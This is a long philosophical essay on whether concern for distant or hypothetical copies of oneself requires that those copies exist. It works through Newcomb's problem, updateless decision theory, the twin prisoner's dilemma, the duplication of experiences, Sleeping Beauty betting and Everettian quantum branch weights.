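# Whether concern for distant or hypothetical copies requires that they exist

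## What it would mean for concern to depend on existence

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The standard method is to list the ways the world might be, weight each one, and ask how well each available action would turn out in each of them. Most decision theorists read a world's weight as the probability that it is the real one. Some philosophers and decision theorists also describe agents who give weight to other quantum branches, possible worlds, simulations or mathematical structures, but they disagree about whether such an agent must first believe that these things exist.

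In a simple example, Anna has a complete description of another world, consisting of its laws and its starting state. She has followed it far enough to know that a machine in that world works out whether she would pay if someone asked her for $10. If she would, the machine spares a prisoner a day of severe pain. Someone now asks Anna for $10. She could read the whole description without learning whether that world exists. An *existence tag* is a mark or weight, added to a world's full description, that indicates the world is real. Does Anna need to know the tag before the prisoner can give her a reason to pay?

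One view is that a person can care about what happens in other worlds without claiming that those worlds exist. Wei Dai, in a comment on *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics* (2026), allows for preferences of this kind about mathematical structures. The post itself, which argues that decision theory needs metaphysics, takes the opposing view and calls concern for what one believes unreal "just a formal trick".

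### Newcomb's problem and the ways to choose

Decision theorists usually evaluate an action by its *expected utility*. They give each outcome a number for how good it is (its utility), multiply it by the outcome's probability given the action, and add up the results. This method treats the existence of the described world like any other uncertain fact. Suppose Anna counts losing $10 as 1 unit and the prisoner's day of pain as 20. If she gives the world one chance in ten of being real, paying is worth 0.1 × 20 = 2 units against a cost of 1, so she should pay. If she gives it less than one chance in twenty, she should keep her money.

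The words "given the action" in this calculation are ambiguous. They could cover everything that Anna's paying would indicate, or only what it would cause. These readings differ in Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick discussed in 1969. Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* works through a version in which a player receives an opaque box as a gift and may also take a transparent box with $1,000 in it. Yesterday a very reliable oracle predicted his choice. A mechanism put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that he would leave the $1,000, and left the box empty if she predicted that he would take it. The player is 99% confident that the prediction is correct, whichever choice he makes, and he knows that nothing he does now can affect it.

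| | Oracle predicted one box | Oracle predicted both |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Evidential decision theorists rank actions by how good a sign each one is. Taking one box is then worth 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 and taking both is worth 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000, so the player should take only one. Causal decision theorists count only what depends causally on the choice. If q is the player's probability that the million is there, one box is worth q × 1,000,000 and both are worth exactly 1,000 more, because q is the same whatever he does. Kment sets out a supporting argument that many philosophers find compelling: if the player could look inside the opaque box, he would take both boxes whatever he saw, and he should defer to the better-informed person he would then be.

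The two camps also disagree about Anna's case. Her payment does not cause the prisoner's relief even if the world is real, so a causal decision theorist can advise her to keep the $10 without taking a view on whether the prisoner exists. The prisoner's existence matters to her choice only if she also counts non-causal links.

Another theory concerns what agents do with observations. *Updating* means setting the weight of every world that conflicts with one's observations to zero and rescaling the rest to add up to 1. Suppose both of Newcomb's boxes are transparent and the player sees the million. After updating, worlds with an empty box have no weight, so an evidential decision theorist agrees with a causal one that taking both boxes for $1,001,000 beats taking one for $1,000,000. *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critical essay on one of the newer theories, defends taking both boxes here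 but grants that almost all the people who take one box end up with a million dollars, while most of those who take both leave with $1,000.

An agent who follows *updateless decision theory* chooses the best *policy*, a rule that fixes what it does after each observation it might make, rather than evaluating each act separately. It evaluates policies using the weights it held before any observation. If the oracle is right 99 times in 100 about which policy a player has, "take one box, whatever I see" has an expected value of $990,000 and "take both, whatever I see" has an expected value of $11,000. The updateless player therefore leaves the $1,000 even when he can see the million in the other box. He is giving weight to a world where that box is empty, even though he can see that he is not in that world.

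### Where existence enters the sum

With an existence tag included, the value of a policy is a sum over worlds:

V(policy) = Σ_w p(w) × e(w) × u(w, policy)

Here p(w) is the weight of world w before any observation, u(w, policy) is how good w is if the agent follows the policy, and e(w) is the existence tag. Newcomb's problem fits this form with two worlds, one where the oracle is right (p = 0.99) and one where she is wrong (p = 0.01). Taking one box yields 1,000,000 in the first and 0 in the second, so the sum is 990,000, as before. Both tags are 1, because the player has no reason to set them otherwise. In Anna's case, whether she pays depends on the tag on the prisoner's world.

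Ordinary decision theory has no separate e. According to Kment, most theories hold that the worth of an option is a weighted average of the values of the worlds where the agent takes it, and each weight is the probability of that world on the supposition that the agent does so. Only one of these worlds can be the actual one, and p(w) is already the probability that it is w, so multiplying by a second probability of being real would count the same doubt twice. The tag becomes a separate number when several worlds might be real together, since their chances of being real then need not add up to 1. In that case p also needs a new reading. It might be a *caring weight*, which measures how much the agent cares about a world, or a *reality weight*, which is supposed to measure how real the world is as a matter of fact.

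On the simplest reading, e(w) is the probability that w is real. If Anna pays even though she gives the prisoner's world no chance of being real, she acts against her own beliefs, like someone who buys a ticket for a lottery she knows is over.

Existence can instead be part of what the agent values. Then e merges with u, and a day of pain counts 20 if somebody really feels it and 0 if nobody does. On this reading, if Anna counts it as 20 either way, she has unusual values but has made no mistake of fact. Utilities can depend on things that never happen. Bradley and Stefánsson, in *Counterfactual Desirability*, extend a standard theory of choice to cover people for whom the value of what occurs depends on what could have occurred. For example, winning nothing may be worse for someone who turned down a guaranteed prize than for someone who was never offered one. But the value there is still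 in the actual outcome, since the person who turned down the prize is real and so is her disappointment. This makes the case a weaker precedent for Anna than it might seem.

The last possibility is that existence limits which worlds belong in the sum. In Kment's framework, the agent's probabilities cover only the worlds that are "epistemically possible" for her, meaning those she cannot rule out as the actual one. On this view, e is either 1 or 0, and if Anna pays for the sake of a world she has ruled out, she is including a world that doesn't belong in the calculation, as if she had counted a novel's victims in a real death toll. Updating sets a similar limit by removing the empty-box worlds once the player has seen the million, but updateless agents refuse to take this step.

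If Anna is certain that the prisoner is not real, the product is zero under all of these treatments. They differ on what mistake she makes if she pays.

### What choices cannot show

When an agent chooses between a benefit in world 1 and a benefit in world 2, nobody can tell from that single choice which treatment the agent follows, because the choice depends only on the product of the numbers.

| | World 1: weight × stake | World 2: weight × stake |
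|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Second agent | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 |

Both agents pick world 2, and both treat the benefit there as worth three times the benefit in the other world. The first agent gives the two worlds equal weight but cares three times as much about what happens in world 2, while the second cares equally about what happens in both but gives world 2 three times the weight.

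Elliott gives the general method in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. An agent's probabilities p can be replaced with any other probabilities c that are positive wherever p is, as long as the utility u of every prize in each state s is multiplied by p(s)/c(s). Multiplying the new utilities by c(s) gives p(s) × u again in every state, so the preferences stay the same. To turn the second agent above into the first, the factor is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 in world 1, which cuts the stake from 2 to 1, and 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 in world 2, which raises it from 2 to 3.

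If Anna pays for the prisoner's sake, no redescription can give the prisoner's world a total weight of zero, since zero times any stake is zero. She can say that the world has no chance of being real, but then some other number, such as a caring weight, must represent her concern.

Leonard Savage's classic theory restores a unique split by adding a rule that, in effect, requires a prize to be worth the same in every state. This rules out the first agent's stakes of 1 and 3 for a single prize. The rule is a sensible convention for most purposes, but here it would assume an answer to the question at issue, which is whether a day of pain in an unreal world matters as much as a day of pain in a real one.

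The arithmetic proves that choices alone do not commit an agent to the existence of the worlds it gives weight to. Some people want to conclude that there is nothing further to ask. In an exchange of comments under *Why does the universe that we live in look like a giant computer?*, one participant proposes describing an agent's preferences formally, without reference to the real world, and then interpreting that description in any convenient mathematical structure. The question of whether the model world is "actually the real world" then never comes up. The other participant objects that his preferences seem to depend logically on the ultimate nature of reality, so he cannot write them down before settling what is real.

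The orthodox view in decision theory supports the larger conclusion. As Easwaran (2014) describes that view in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, preferences are fundamental, and theorists derive probabilities and utilities from them as mathematical constructs. If this view is right, the two agents in the table do not differ in any way, and it makes no sense to ask whether Anna believes in the prisoner's world or merely cares about it.

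Realists about *credences*, an agent's degrees of belief, reply that these are psychological states that help to cause preferences, so two people can have the same preferences from different causes. Realists must admit that some differences between sets of numbers are only differences of notation. Zynda's *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief* (2000) showed that the preferences behind expected utility theory also fit degrees of belief that break the laws of probability. His example replaces every probability p with 9p + 1 and changes the rule for combining beliefs with utilities to match. Elliott accepts that this describes the same psychology in different units, as inches and metres can describe the same length. Trading probability against utility is different, because in the example above a stake of 2 has to become 1 in one world and 3 in the other, and no conversion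 of units turns the same number into two different ones. For the realist, the two agents therefore have different minds and happen to make the same choices.

Elliott aims to work out what realism is committed to, and a convinced constructivist (someone who holds the orthodox view) could accept all the mathematics without changing their mind. Easwaran gives some reasons for starting with belief. Many philosophers hold that the basic standards for belief come from the aim of getting at the truth, and it is hard to see how a pattern among preferences could supply them. The orthodox view also makes it impossible to advise anyone to maximise expected utility, because on that view having certain probabilities and utilities just *is* having preferences that line up with them. Easwaran does not claim that this is enough to refute the orthodox view, but I think most readers will find that it makes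 the inference from equal choices to equal beliefs look hasty.

An observer could also learn why Anna pays by watching how she responds to good evidence that the prisoner's world does not exist. The evidence should stop her if she pays because she believes that the world is real, but it gives her no reason to stop if she cares about the prisoner either way. This test works only where evidence could bear on whether a world exists, and for some kinds of world it is hard to imagine what such evidence would be.

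### Conditional and unconditional concern

It is ordinary to care about some things that never happen. A woman who has been drinking takes a taxi home because she might crash if she drove. The crash never happens, and she need not suppose that it happens anywhere else. Every choice similarly involves outcomes that never happen. *Why would you do that?* describes comparing two acts, in loose terms, as asking how good the world would be if we chose each one, and at most one of those worlds comes about. Hedden's *Counterfactual Decision Theory* (2023) likewise defends evaluating an act by the outcomes that would likely occur if the agent performed it.

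*Conditional concern* is a judgement of how good or bad a world would be if it were real. It doesn't require believing that the world exists, and people on both sides of the dispute have it. Someone who thinks only real suffering counts can agree that an imagined prisoner's day would be terrible if the prisoner existed.

An agent has *unconditional concern* for a world if she gives it weight in a decision now, whether or not she believes it is real. The woman in the taxi has no such concern for the crash, because she would stop considering it if she learned that the car could not start. Anna shows unconditional concern if she pays while certain that the prisoner's world is not real.

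All deliberation involves weighing outcomes that will never happen, but this does not by itself justify weighing worlds that do not exist, because concern for such outcomes is conditional. The crash matters because it could become real if the woman drove. Anna's concern for the prisoner's world would have to be unconditional, since nothing she does could make that world real. Her concern therefore needs a separate defence, and the dispute about existence is over whether one is possible.

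The player with the transparent boxes moves from one kind of concern to the other when he looks. Before he looks, the box might be empty, and he can weigh that possibility like any other uncertain outcome. After he has seen the million, the updateless calculation still gives the empty-box world its old weight. If he settled on his policy beforehand, he can say that he is keeping to a plan. If he didn't, he has to hold that the empty-box world is in some way real, or that it deserves weight without being real, or explain in some other way why he should give up $1,000 because of a possibility he has ruled out.

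## A copy of the agent elsewhere in the same universe

Anna knew the prisoner's world only from a description. Suppose instead that she may have an exact duplicate on a distant planet in our own universe. Either the duplicate is there or it isn't, so Anna can assign a probability, q, to its existence, as she might to life on another planet. The existence tag in her calculation is then q. She could still have two different reasons for taking the duplicate into account, and she could accept either without the other. The first is that it chooses as she does, so she can infer what it will do from her own decision. The second is that she may value how its life goes.

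### The twin prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses a version in which the players are a deterministic computer program, which wants money only for itself, and its exact copy. The authorities make the copy, move it far away and give both programs exactly the same inputs. Each can send $1,000,000 to the other or take $1,000 for itself. They are too far apart for even a light signal to carry news of one program's choice to the other in time.

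Causal decision theorists advise the program to defect and take the $1,000, for the same reason they take both of Newcomb's boxes. If the program is 99% confident that its twin will defect, they value defecting at 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = $11,000 and cooperating at $10,000.

Carlsmith objects that the program shouldn't expect $10,000 if it cooperates. Two copies of a deterministic program with the same inputs must do the same thing, so one can't cooperate while the other defects. The program will therefore receive $1,000,000 if it cooperates and $1,000 if it defects. Carlsmith illustrates this by giving each program a whiteboard. Whatever one program writes on its own board also appears on its twin's, and it couldn't make the boards differ even for a prize of $10 million.

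Defenders of taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem often complain that the oracle has set things up to enrich people who choose irrationally. That complaint doesn't apply here, because there is no oracle and the twins face the same options. Defenders can still say that a program that cooperated would have been $1,000 richer if it had defected. This is true if "would" means holding the twin's choice fixed while the program's own choice varies, but Carlsmith argues that the two choices cannot differ.

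His argument works only if the program has a real choice, even though its code and its state at the time of copying allow only one result. Compatibilists, who think that people can choose freely in a deterministic world, accept that it can have one. On their view, the program, by choosing, settles what that code and state were always going to produce, both in its own room and in its twin's. Someone who denies that a determined program has any options can't say either that it ought to cooperate or that it ought to defect.

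Carlsmith thinks the argument still holds if the players differ slightly, such as through copying errors or hats of different colours, as long as their choices remain strongly correlated. He is less sure about a case where one player sees a light showing that its twin has already chosen, because the twin saw no such light and this difference might well affect what each does.

### What the chance of existence changes

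The twin in Carlsmith's case certainly exists. Suppose instead that Anna is unsure whether she has a duplicate, and an organiser lets her pay 1 unit to give it 3 units. If the duplicate exists, it has the same offer and chooses as she does, and the organiser delivers the gifts once both have chosen. If there is no duplicate, Anna's payment buys nothing.

A selfish Anna who reasons causally never pays, because paying costs her 1 and has no effect on what she receives. If she is selfish but counts the correlation, she expects a probability q of receiving 3 when she pays and nothing when she doesn't, so paying is worth 3q − 1. If she also values the duplicate's welfare as much as her own, she adds its net gain of 3 − 1 = 2, again with probability q, for a total of 5q − 1.

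| Anna's way of choosing | Value of paying over not paying | She pays if |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, selfish | −1 | never |
| Causal, values the duplicate equally | 3q − 1 | q > 1/3 |
| Counts the correlation, selfish | 3q − 1 | q > 1/3 |
| Counts the correlation, values the duplicate equally | 5q − 1 | q > 1/5 |

The causal reasoner who values the duplicate and the selfish agent who counts the correlation have the same threshold for different reasons. The causal reasoner pays because the duplicate would gain 3 units, while the selfish agent pays because she expects to be paid herself. An observer could tell them apart by replacing the duplicate with a stranger whose choice is unrelated to Anna's. The causal reasoner would still pay when q is above 1/3, provided she values the stranger as much as the duplicate, but the selfish agent would stop paying.

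An imperfect match raises the selfish agent's threshold. Suppose the duplicate pays with probability 0.9 if Anna pays and 0.1 if she doesn't. Paying then raises her expected receipts by 3 × 0.8 × q, so she needs q to be above 5/12.

The number of copies matters too. In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Caspar Oesterheld describes a game, adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, with 20 participants who think alike. Each can either give every other participant $2 or take $5 for herself. If everyone gives, each ends up with 19 × 2 = $38, and if everyone takes, each has $5. Hofstadter calls cooperating because of such a correlation *superrationality*. Suppose a participant doubts whether all the others exist. If those who do are exact copies of her, they will give her $2 each if she gives, so she should give if she expects more than 2.5 of them to exist.

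Distant agents can help each other even if nothing passes between them. Oesterheld imagines an agent who cares only about reducing suffering, in a place where little suffering is left. She can reduce it slightly further, which adds 1 to her own utility, or build a happy society full of art and science, which adds 100 to the utility of distant agents who value such things. One of those agents might live among plenty of art and a great deal of suffering, and face the opposite choice. If the two reason alike, each can expect the other to help if she helps. This works only if both care about what happens far away, so a selfish agent who cares only about her own planet gains nothing from the correlation.

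Oesterheld bases his case on the physical claim that we probably live in a universe, or a collection of universes, large enough to contain many agents who reason as we do. In Anna's game too, everyone in the table would keep their money if they learned that there was no duplicate, so none of them shows unconditional concern.

### Whether a second identical experience counts

The threshold of 1/5 depends on counting the duplicate's welfare in addition to Anna's. But an exact duplicate with the same inputs has exactly the same experiences as Anna, and some people doubt that their occurring twice adds anything.

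In *Quantity of experience* (2006), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks how many experiences there are when two brains are in the same conscious state. *Duplication* is the thesis that there are two experiences that feel the same. *Unification* is the thesis that there is only one, with two brains underlying it. This question is separate from personal identity, because one person might have two experiences at once, or two people might share one.

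The answer affects whether Anna should pay. If she values all welfare equally and accepts Unification, she counts the shared gain of 2 once if the duplicate exists and her loss of 1 if it doesn't. Paying is then worth 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1, where q is her credence that the duplicate exists, so her threshold goes back up to 1/3. If q is 1/4, she should pay if she accepts Duplication but keep her money if she accepts Unification.

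Bostrom defends Duplication. If Unification were true, copying a brain in severe pain would add no pain, so suffering would be no reason to avoid making the copy. And if the universe is infinite, as he thinks quite likely, chance processes produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever we do. Under Unification, nobody could then cause any pain or pleasure, because every such experience would exist anyway.

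He also argues that Unification would make it hard to learn from observation. Scientists measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 K. In an infinite universe a few observers read 3.1 K by mistake, and we can dismiss that reading because many more observers read 2.7 K. Under Unification each exact experience occurs only once, however many brains have it, so experiences of the mistaken reading would be as common as those of the correct one.

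By contrast, Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, imagines that you and your duplicate lie unconscious next to each other while your bodies are exchanged bit by bit. You don't seem to switch places at any step, yet by the end you seem to have done so. Zuboff concludes that a single person occupies both bodies and will experience both awakenings. Bostrom replies that each lump of brain matter supports its own experience throughout. This seems right about the number of experiences, because Zuboff's thought experiment concerns whose experiences they are.

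Another worry is that the number of copies may be indefinite. *The ethics of copying conscious states and the many worlds* describes an "Ignore-Copies" view, on which the number of physical copies of an experience is not well defined and so cannot matter. Bostrom's own examples show how counting can become difficult. He imagines a computer running a conscious program, with every wire split lengthwise and the halves then moved apart. He thinks the duplication happens when insulation goes between the halves, because only then could each half compute on different inputs. If the insulation is leaky, he thinks, there can be a fractional number of experiences. Such cases are a problem for anyone who wants whole numbers, but they give little reason to doubt the count for Anna, whose duplicate is on another planet and shares no parts with her.

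### Counting two experiences and valuing only one

Even if there are two experiences, they might not be worth twice as much as one. Wei Dai's *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* tests this with a choice about 100 identical simulations of humanity, running perfectly synchronised on separate computers. The organisation running them is almost out of money. It can shut down 99 copies and keep one going until the end of the universe. Or it can take a fair gamble at 99 to 1, which keeps all 100 running if it wins and ends them all if it loses.

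The expected number of surviving copies is 1 in both cases, since 0.01 × 100 = 1, so a utilitarian who adds up the value of each copy separately is indifferent. Dai prefers the single certain copy and guesses that most people would. He calls the intuition behind this "identical copy immortality", the idea that extra copies add little value and losing some takes little away, as long as one survives. If any number of surviving copies is worth the same as one, the certain copy has an expected value of 1 and the gamble 0.01.

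Some commenters on the post attributed the preference to risk aversion. But people avoid risks with money largely because their first $100 is worth more to them than their last. To explain the preference about simulations the same way, we would need to know why the first copy is worth more than the hundredth, which was the original puzzle.

A comment under the same post describes a case that involves no gamble. There are nine identical copies of Bob and one Alice, all with equally good lives, and eight of the ten must die. The commenter thinks it obvious that all eight should be Bobs, but someone who counts every copy in full has no reason to favor Alice. Compared with the simulations, this case is better evidence that copies count for less, although a preference for variety would also explain the commenter's judgment.

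Some readers don't share Dai's intuition. One finds it very natural to think that 100 copies have 100 times as much experience. Another would take the gamble, because a certain loss of 99 beings seems to them worse than a chance of saving everyone. In a further comment, a reader asks what would change if somebody else were sure to keep 50 more copies running. The reader argues that anyone who thinks one copy is enough should then see nothing wrong with switching off all 100 and spending the money on a good time. The reader objects to doing that, and concludes that extra copies count.

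The same difficulty arises for anyone who believes in an infinite universe. If copies of us exist elsewhere by chance, the view that one copy is enough implies that our deaths hardly matter. Dai recognizes that the view may extend this far, and even to copies in other quantum branches, and says he has no theory of where it should stop. A commenter suggests that the intuition covers only copies fairly near each other. This avoids that implication about our deaths, but it requires an explanation of why distance should matter. It would also mean that Anna's far-off duplicate counts in full, which brings her threshold back to 1/5.

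### Sleeping Beauty and the chocolate bets

These judgements about value can affect numbers that look like plain probabilities. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and after each waking they give her a drug that makes her forget it. People disagree about how probable she should think heads is when she wakes. Some say 1/2 because the coin is fair, and others say 1/3 because, over many repetitions, only a third of her wakings would follow heads.

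In *Probabilities are not the right concept* (2026), David Matolcsi tries to settle the question by asking how Sleeping Beauty should bet. If she bets at each waking, winning $2 on heads and losing $1 on tails, she breaks even on average, because she wakes once on heads and twice on tails. These odds correspond to a probability of 1/3 for heads.

Because the value of money varies with circumstances, he then switches to chocolate. Each time Beauty wakes, she chooses between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a new random number is below p. The p at which she is indifferent is supposed to be her probability of heads.

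Suppose that two identical, forgotten chocolates are worth exactly twice as much as one. Betting on heads is worth 1/2, since she eats one piece half the time. Betting on the generator gives her p pieces on average after heads and 2p after tails:

1/2 = (1/2)p + (1/2)(2p) = 3p/2, so p = 1/3.

Now suppose that eating the chocolate twice is no better than eating it once. Betting on heads is still worth 1/2. After tails, the generator fails her at both wakings with probability (1 − p)², so she has the experience at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)² = 2p − p²:

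1/2 = (1/2)p + (1/2)(2p − p²), so p² − 3p + 1 = 0 and p = (3 − √5)/2 ≈ 0.382.

Matolcsi thinks the second chocolate adds something, but less than the first, which puts his number between these two. If it adds half as much, p is about 0.354. The coin and the wakings stay the same, and only the value of a repeated experience changes. When he replaces the chocolate with a happy planet appearing somewhere far away, his number is 1/3 again, presumably because a second planet is worth as much as the first.

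One commenter on *Probabilities are not the right concept* objects that nobody could have exactly the same experience twice, because quantum physics rules out perfect copies of a person's physical state. Two chocolates would then count double, as they would if two different people ate them. The objection assumes that any physical difference, however small, changes the experience. It also does not apply to Carlsmith's twins or Dai's simulations, since computers can run the same program twice.

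Another objection in the comments, which the arithmetic supports, is that betting odds mix up probability with utility. If all that matters is having the experience at least once, a bet on tails is also worth 1/2, so Beauty's number for tails is 0.382 as well. The two numbers add up to 0.764, but the probabilities of heads and tails must add up to 1. If the generator drew one number for the whole experiment, the same value judgement would give 1/2 for each. Since 0.382 depends on the structure of the bet and on her values, it is a poor candidate for her degree of belief.

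Matolcsi takes such results as a reason to give up on probabilities in such puzzles and ask only which action is better. A realist about credences can conclude only that bets are a bad way to define them when the outcome affects how many people take the bet or how many times one person wakes and takes it.

The same thing happens if someone offers Anna a chocolate bet on whether her duplicate exists. Suppose her credence that it exists is 1/2, and that the duplicate, if it exists, gets the same offer with a separate random number. If she counts only her own chocolate, she is indifferent at p = 1/2. If she adds up everyone's chocolate, betting on the duplicate is worth (1/2) × 2 = 1 and the generator is worth 3p/2, so she is indifferent at p = 2/3. If she cares only that the experience happens at least once, she is indifferent at about p = 0.382. Her credence is the same in all three cases,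 and even if she had proof that the duplicate exists, she would not know from that how much its chocolate should count.

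## The other branches of a quantum measurement

Anna could not be sure that her duplicate existed, so her calculation used the probability that it did. If one interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, this kind of doubt does not arise after a measurement with two possible results, because the measurement leaves two later versions of the person who made it, and both are real.

Quantum theory describes an unmeasured atom as a *superposition*, a combination of several definite states. Each state has an *amplitude*, a number whose squared size is the state's weight, and the weights add up to 1. Physicists predict results with the *Born rule*, which sets the probability of each result equal to the weight of the corresponding state. Textbooks usually add that measurement makes the superposition *collapse* into one state.

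Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that no collapse happens. On his interpretation, the superposition spreads from the atom to the instrument and then to the person reading it, so that she has seen one result in one *branch* and the other result in another. Blackshaw and Franklin (2026) explain in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* that the modern version identifies branching with *decoherence*, a physical process that keeps the branches from interfering with each other.

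Suppose Anna is about to measure an atom whose "up" state has weight 0.9 and whose "down" state has weight 0.1. She can pay $10 for a bet that returns $15 if the result is up. If only one result will happen, her expected gain from the bet is 0.9 × $15 − $10 = $3.50. If Everett is right and she takes the bet, she will certainly have one successor who is $5 richer and another who is $10 poorer. Both are real, so the existence tag is 1 for each and gives her no basis for favouring either.

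| How Anna weights her successors | Sees up, gains $5 | Sees down, loses $10 | Value of the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| By branch weight | 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 | 0.1 × −10 = −1 | +3.5 |
| Equally | 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 | 0.5 × −10 = −5 | −2.5 |

If Anna goes by branch weight, she bets exactly as she would if she believed in a single result with a probability of 0.9. The dispute is over whether she should go by branch weight, given that she now believes the copy of her who loses the bet exists.

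### The Deutsch–Wallace argument

The physicist David Deutsch argued in 1999 that rationality alone settles the matter in favour of branch weights, and the philosopher David Wallace developed the proof in a series of papers. It concerns an agent choosing between quantum bets. A bet consists of a state to measure, a quantity to measure on it and a payoff for each result. Hilary Greaves (2003), in *Understanding Deutsch's Probability in a Deterministic Multiverse*, lists what the proof requires of the agent's preferences:

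- They obey close analogues of the usual axioms of decision theory. For example, an agent who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C.
- They attach to physical situations. If two mathematical descriptions fit the same situation, the agent is indifferent between them. Greaves calls this *physicality*.
- They obey *measurement neutrality*. If two bets have the same state, quantity and payoffs, the agent is indifferent between them, however the measuring is done.

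The proof starts with results of equal weight. Wallace (2005) explains this step in plain terms in *Three kinds of branching universe*, an unpublished paper that he warns he may no longer endorse. Suppose up and down each have weight 1/2. Game 1 pays Anna if the result is up, and Game 2 pays her if it is down. After either game, a machine erases every record of the result and of which game she played. Both games then leave two branches of weight 1/2, one where she has the money and one where she doesn't. Since the games lead to the same physical state, she has no reason to prefer either. She cares only about the money and doesn't mind the erasure, so she should also be indifferent between the games when nothing is erased. She therefore gives the two results equal weight in her decisions.

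This symmetry argument would fail if only one result occurred, because someone who knew the result would be up would choose Game 1, whatever the weights were. In Everett's picture, both results occur, so there is no fact about which single result will occur.

The next step deals with unequal weights. Anna can measure her 0.9 atom indirectly by first linking it to a second system with ten possible readings, so that nine readings go with up, one goes with down, and each has weight 0.1. Because the readings have equal weights, she must treat them equally, and the bet is worth (9 × 5 − 10)/10 = 3.5. Measurement neutrality then requires her to give the bet the same value if she measures the atom directly. Further steps extend the result to weights that are not fractions and to any number of results.

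An agent who counts branches equally can accept all of this except the move to direct measurement. She also values the bet at 3.5 when there are ten branches, but she values it at −2.5 when there are two, so she rejects measurement neutrality.

Wallace argues that counting branches leads to contradictions. He imagines a universe whose branches have no weights. A coin splits it into a heads branch and a tails branch, and the heads branch then splits again. By the erasure argument, heads counts for 1/2 at the first split. But a single three-way split could produce the same three branches, and then heads would count for 2/3. After erasure the two histories end in the same state, so a bet on heads should have the same value in both. Weights remove the contradiction because the branches produced by a split share the weight of the original branch. The two-stage split then gives weights of 1/4,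 1/4 and 1/2, which is a physically different state from three branches of weight 1/3.

Greaves and Wallace also point out that quantum mechanics gives no definite number of branches to count. Decoherence separates branches only approximately, and a finer description of the same situation contains more of them. If a finer description split Anna's losing branch into nine and left the winning branch whole, equal counting would value her bet at (5 − 9 × 10)/10 = −8.5 instead of −2.5. The losing branches would still have a total weight of 0.1, so the bet would still be worth 3.5 by weight.

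### Caring about every successor

Decision theory normally deals with uncertainty, but it is hard to say what Anna is uncertain about, since she knows the atom's state and knows that both results will occur. The philosopher Simon Saunders argues that she should still feel unsure which successor she will become. On his account, she can't expect to experience nothing, because having two successors is not death, or to see both results together, because neither successor will. He concludes that she should expect to see one result without knowing which.

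Greaves thinks this leaves out the right answer, which is that Anna should expect to see up and should also expect to see down. One later person will see up and another will see down, and both continue her life. Greaves and Saunders agree that being the same person over time consists in physical and psychological connections, so there is no further fact about which successor is really Anna for her to be ignorant of.

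Each successor will be uncertain which branch she is in until she reads the dial. Greaves accepts that an argument for betting by weight could start from this uncertainty, but she thinks it would hide the real reason for betting that way. In her example, if a person signs a form, the successor who sees down gets chocolate and the one who sees up has to eat olives, which the signer hates. If the person doesn't sign, neither successor eats anything. If chocolate is as much better than nothing as olives are worse, the person should sign if the down branch has more than half the weight. According to Greaves, this is because the signer cares more about the successor in that branch.

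On this reading, the numbers in the proof are caring weights, which measure how much a person cares about each branch. Greaves adopts Derek Parfit's idea that concern for one's own future is just concern for later people who are connected to oneself in the right way. Someone with two such successors has the ordinary reason to care about both, and the squared amplitudes of their branches determine how much.

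She thinks low-weight successors are as real as any others, because "being real is an all-or-nothing affair", but she would say that there is less of them. This keeps the existence tag at 1 everywhere, although "less of them" sounds a lot like a reality weight.

Greaves admits that her reading makes measurement neutrality less plausible. If Anna were going to see a single result and didn't know which, it would be natural for her not to care how the instrument worked. But if she cares about all her successors, it isn't obvious why she should ignore the choice of instrument, since it might affect who they are. Greaves calls measurement neutrality the weak point of the proof. She believes it is true but doesn't think it is obvious enough to serve as an axiom.

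She therefore suggests accepting the Born rule as something close to a basic principle of rationality. She argues in its favour that branch counting is incoherent and that other systematic rules are extremely hard to find. She compares the principle with self-interest. A person can refuse to care about her future self without contradicting herself, but we still think she has reason to care. On this view, the Deutsch–Wallace proof shows only that the Born rule fits together with the other axioms.

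In *Probability in the Everett World*, the philosopher Huw Price replies that systematic rivals to the Born rule are easy to make. His "Heretic" changes the atom's state by a fixed mathematical operation and then applies the Born rule to the altered state. When up and down each have weight 1/2, she might act on weights of 1/3 and 2/3. She then prefers Game 2, which pays on down, and erasing the records afterwards doesn't change her mind. Her rule looks arbitrary, and few people would adopt it, but the proof was supposed to show that she is irrational. Price argues that it can do so only by assuming that she should use the true state.

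### Whether weight is a reason to care less

Price (2008), in *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, asks why a real person's pain should matter less because it occurs in a branch of low weight. He imagines that a shark has bitten off his right leg. Surgeons offer to copy his left leg and attach the copy, with a small risk that he will lose the good leg too. He would accept. Then he learns that they will copy his whole body and take the leg from the copy, who will wake up legless. This bothers him much more than the risk did, and it still bothers him if the legless man is in another branch of very low weight.

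Price explains the difference through what he calls the *Credence-Existence Link*. Before an ordinary operation, we largely disregard the version of ourselves who comes out worse, because we are confident that he will never exist. Anna could discount the loser of her bet for the same reason if only one result occurred, since there would probably be no such person. But if she accepts Everett's view, she is certain that the loser will exist, so Greaves needs a different reason for discounting the loser.

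Without such a reason, Price thinks, the choice looks like one about sharing benefits and harms among a group. Adding up the benefits in such choices is controversial because it lets small gains for many people outweigh a large loss for one. Anna might follow a rule against harming some successors merely to give others a modest gain, in which case she would refuse her bet even if the winning branch had a weight of 0.99.

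Even dominance, the principle that an option is better if it benefits some and harms nobody, is open to dispute in such cases. Price could write a will that leaves $1,000 to each of his seven children, or one that leaves $1,100 to six of them and $1,000 to the seventh. Nobody is worse off under the second will, but many people would call it worse because it is unjust.

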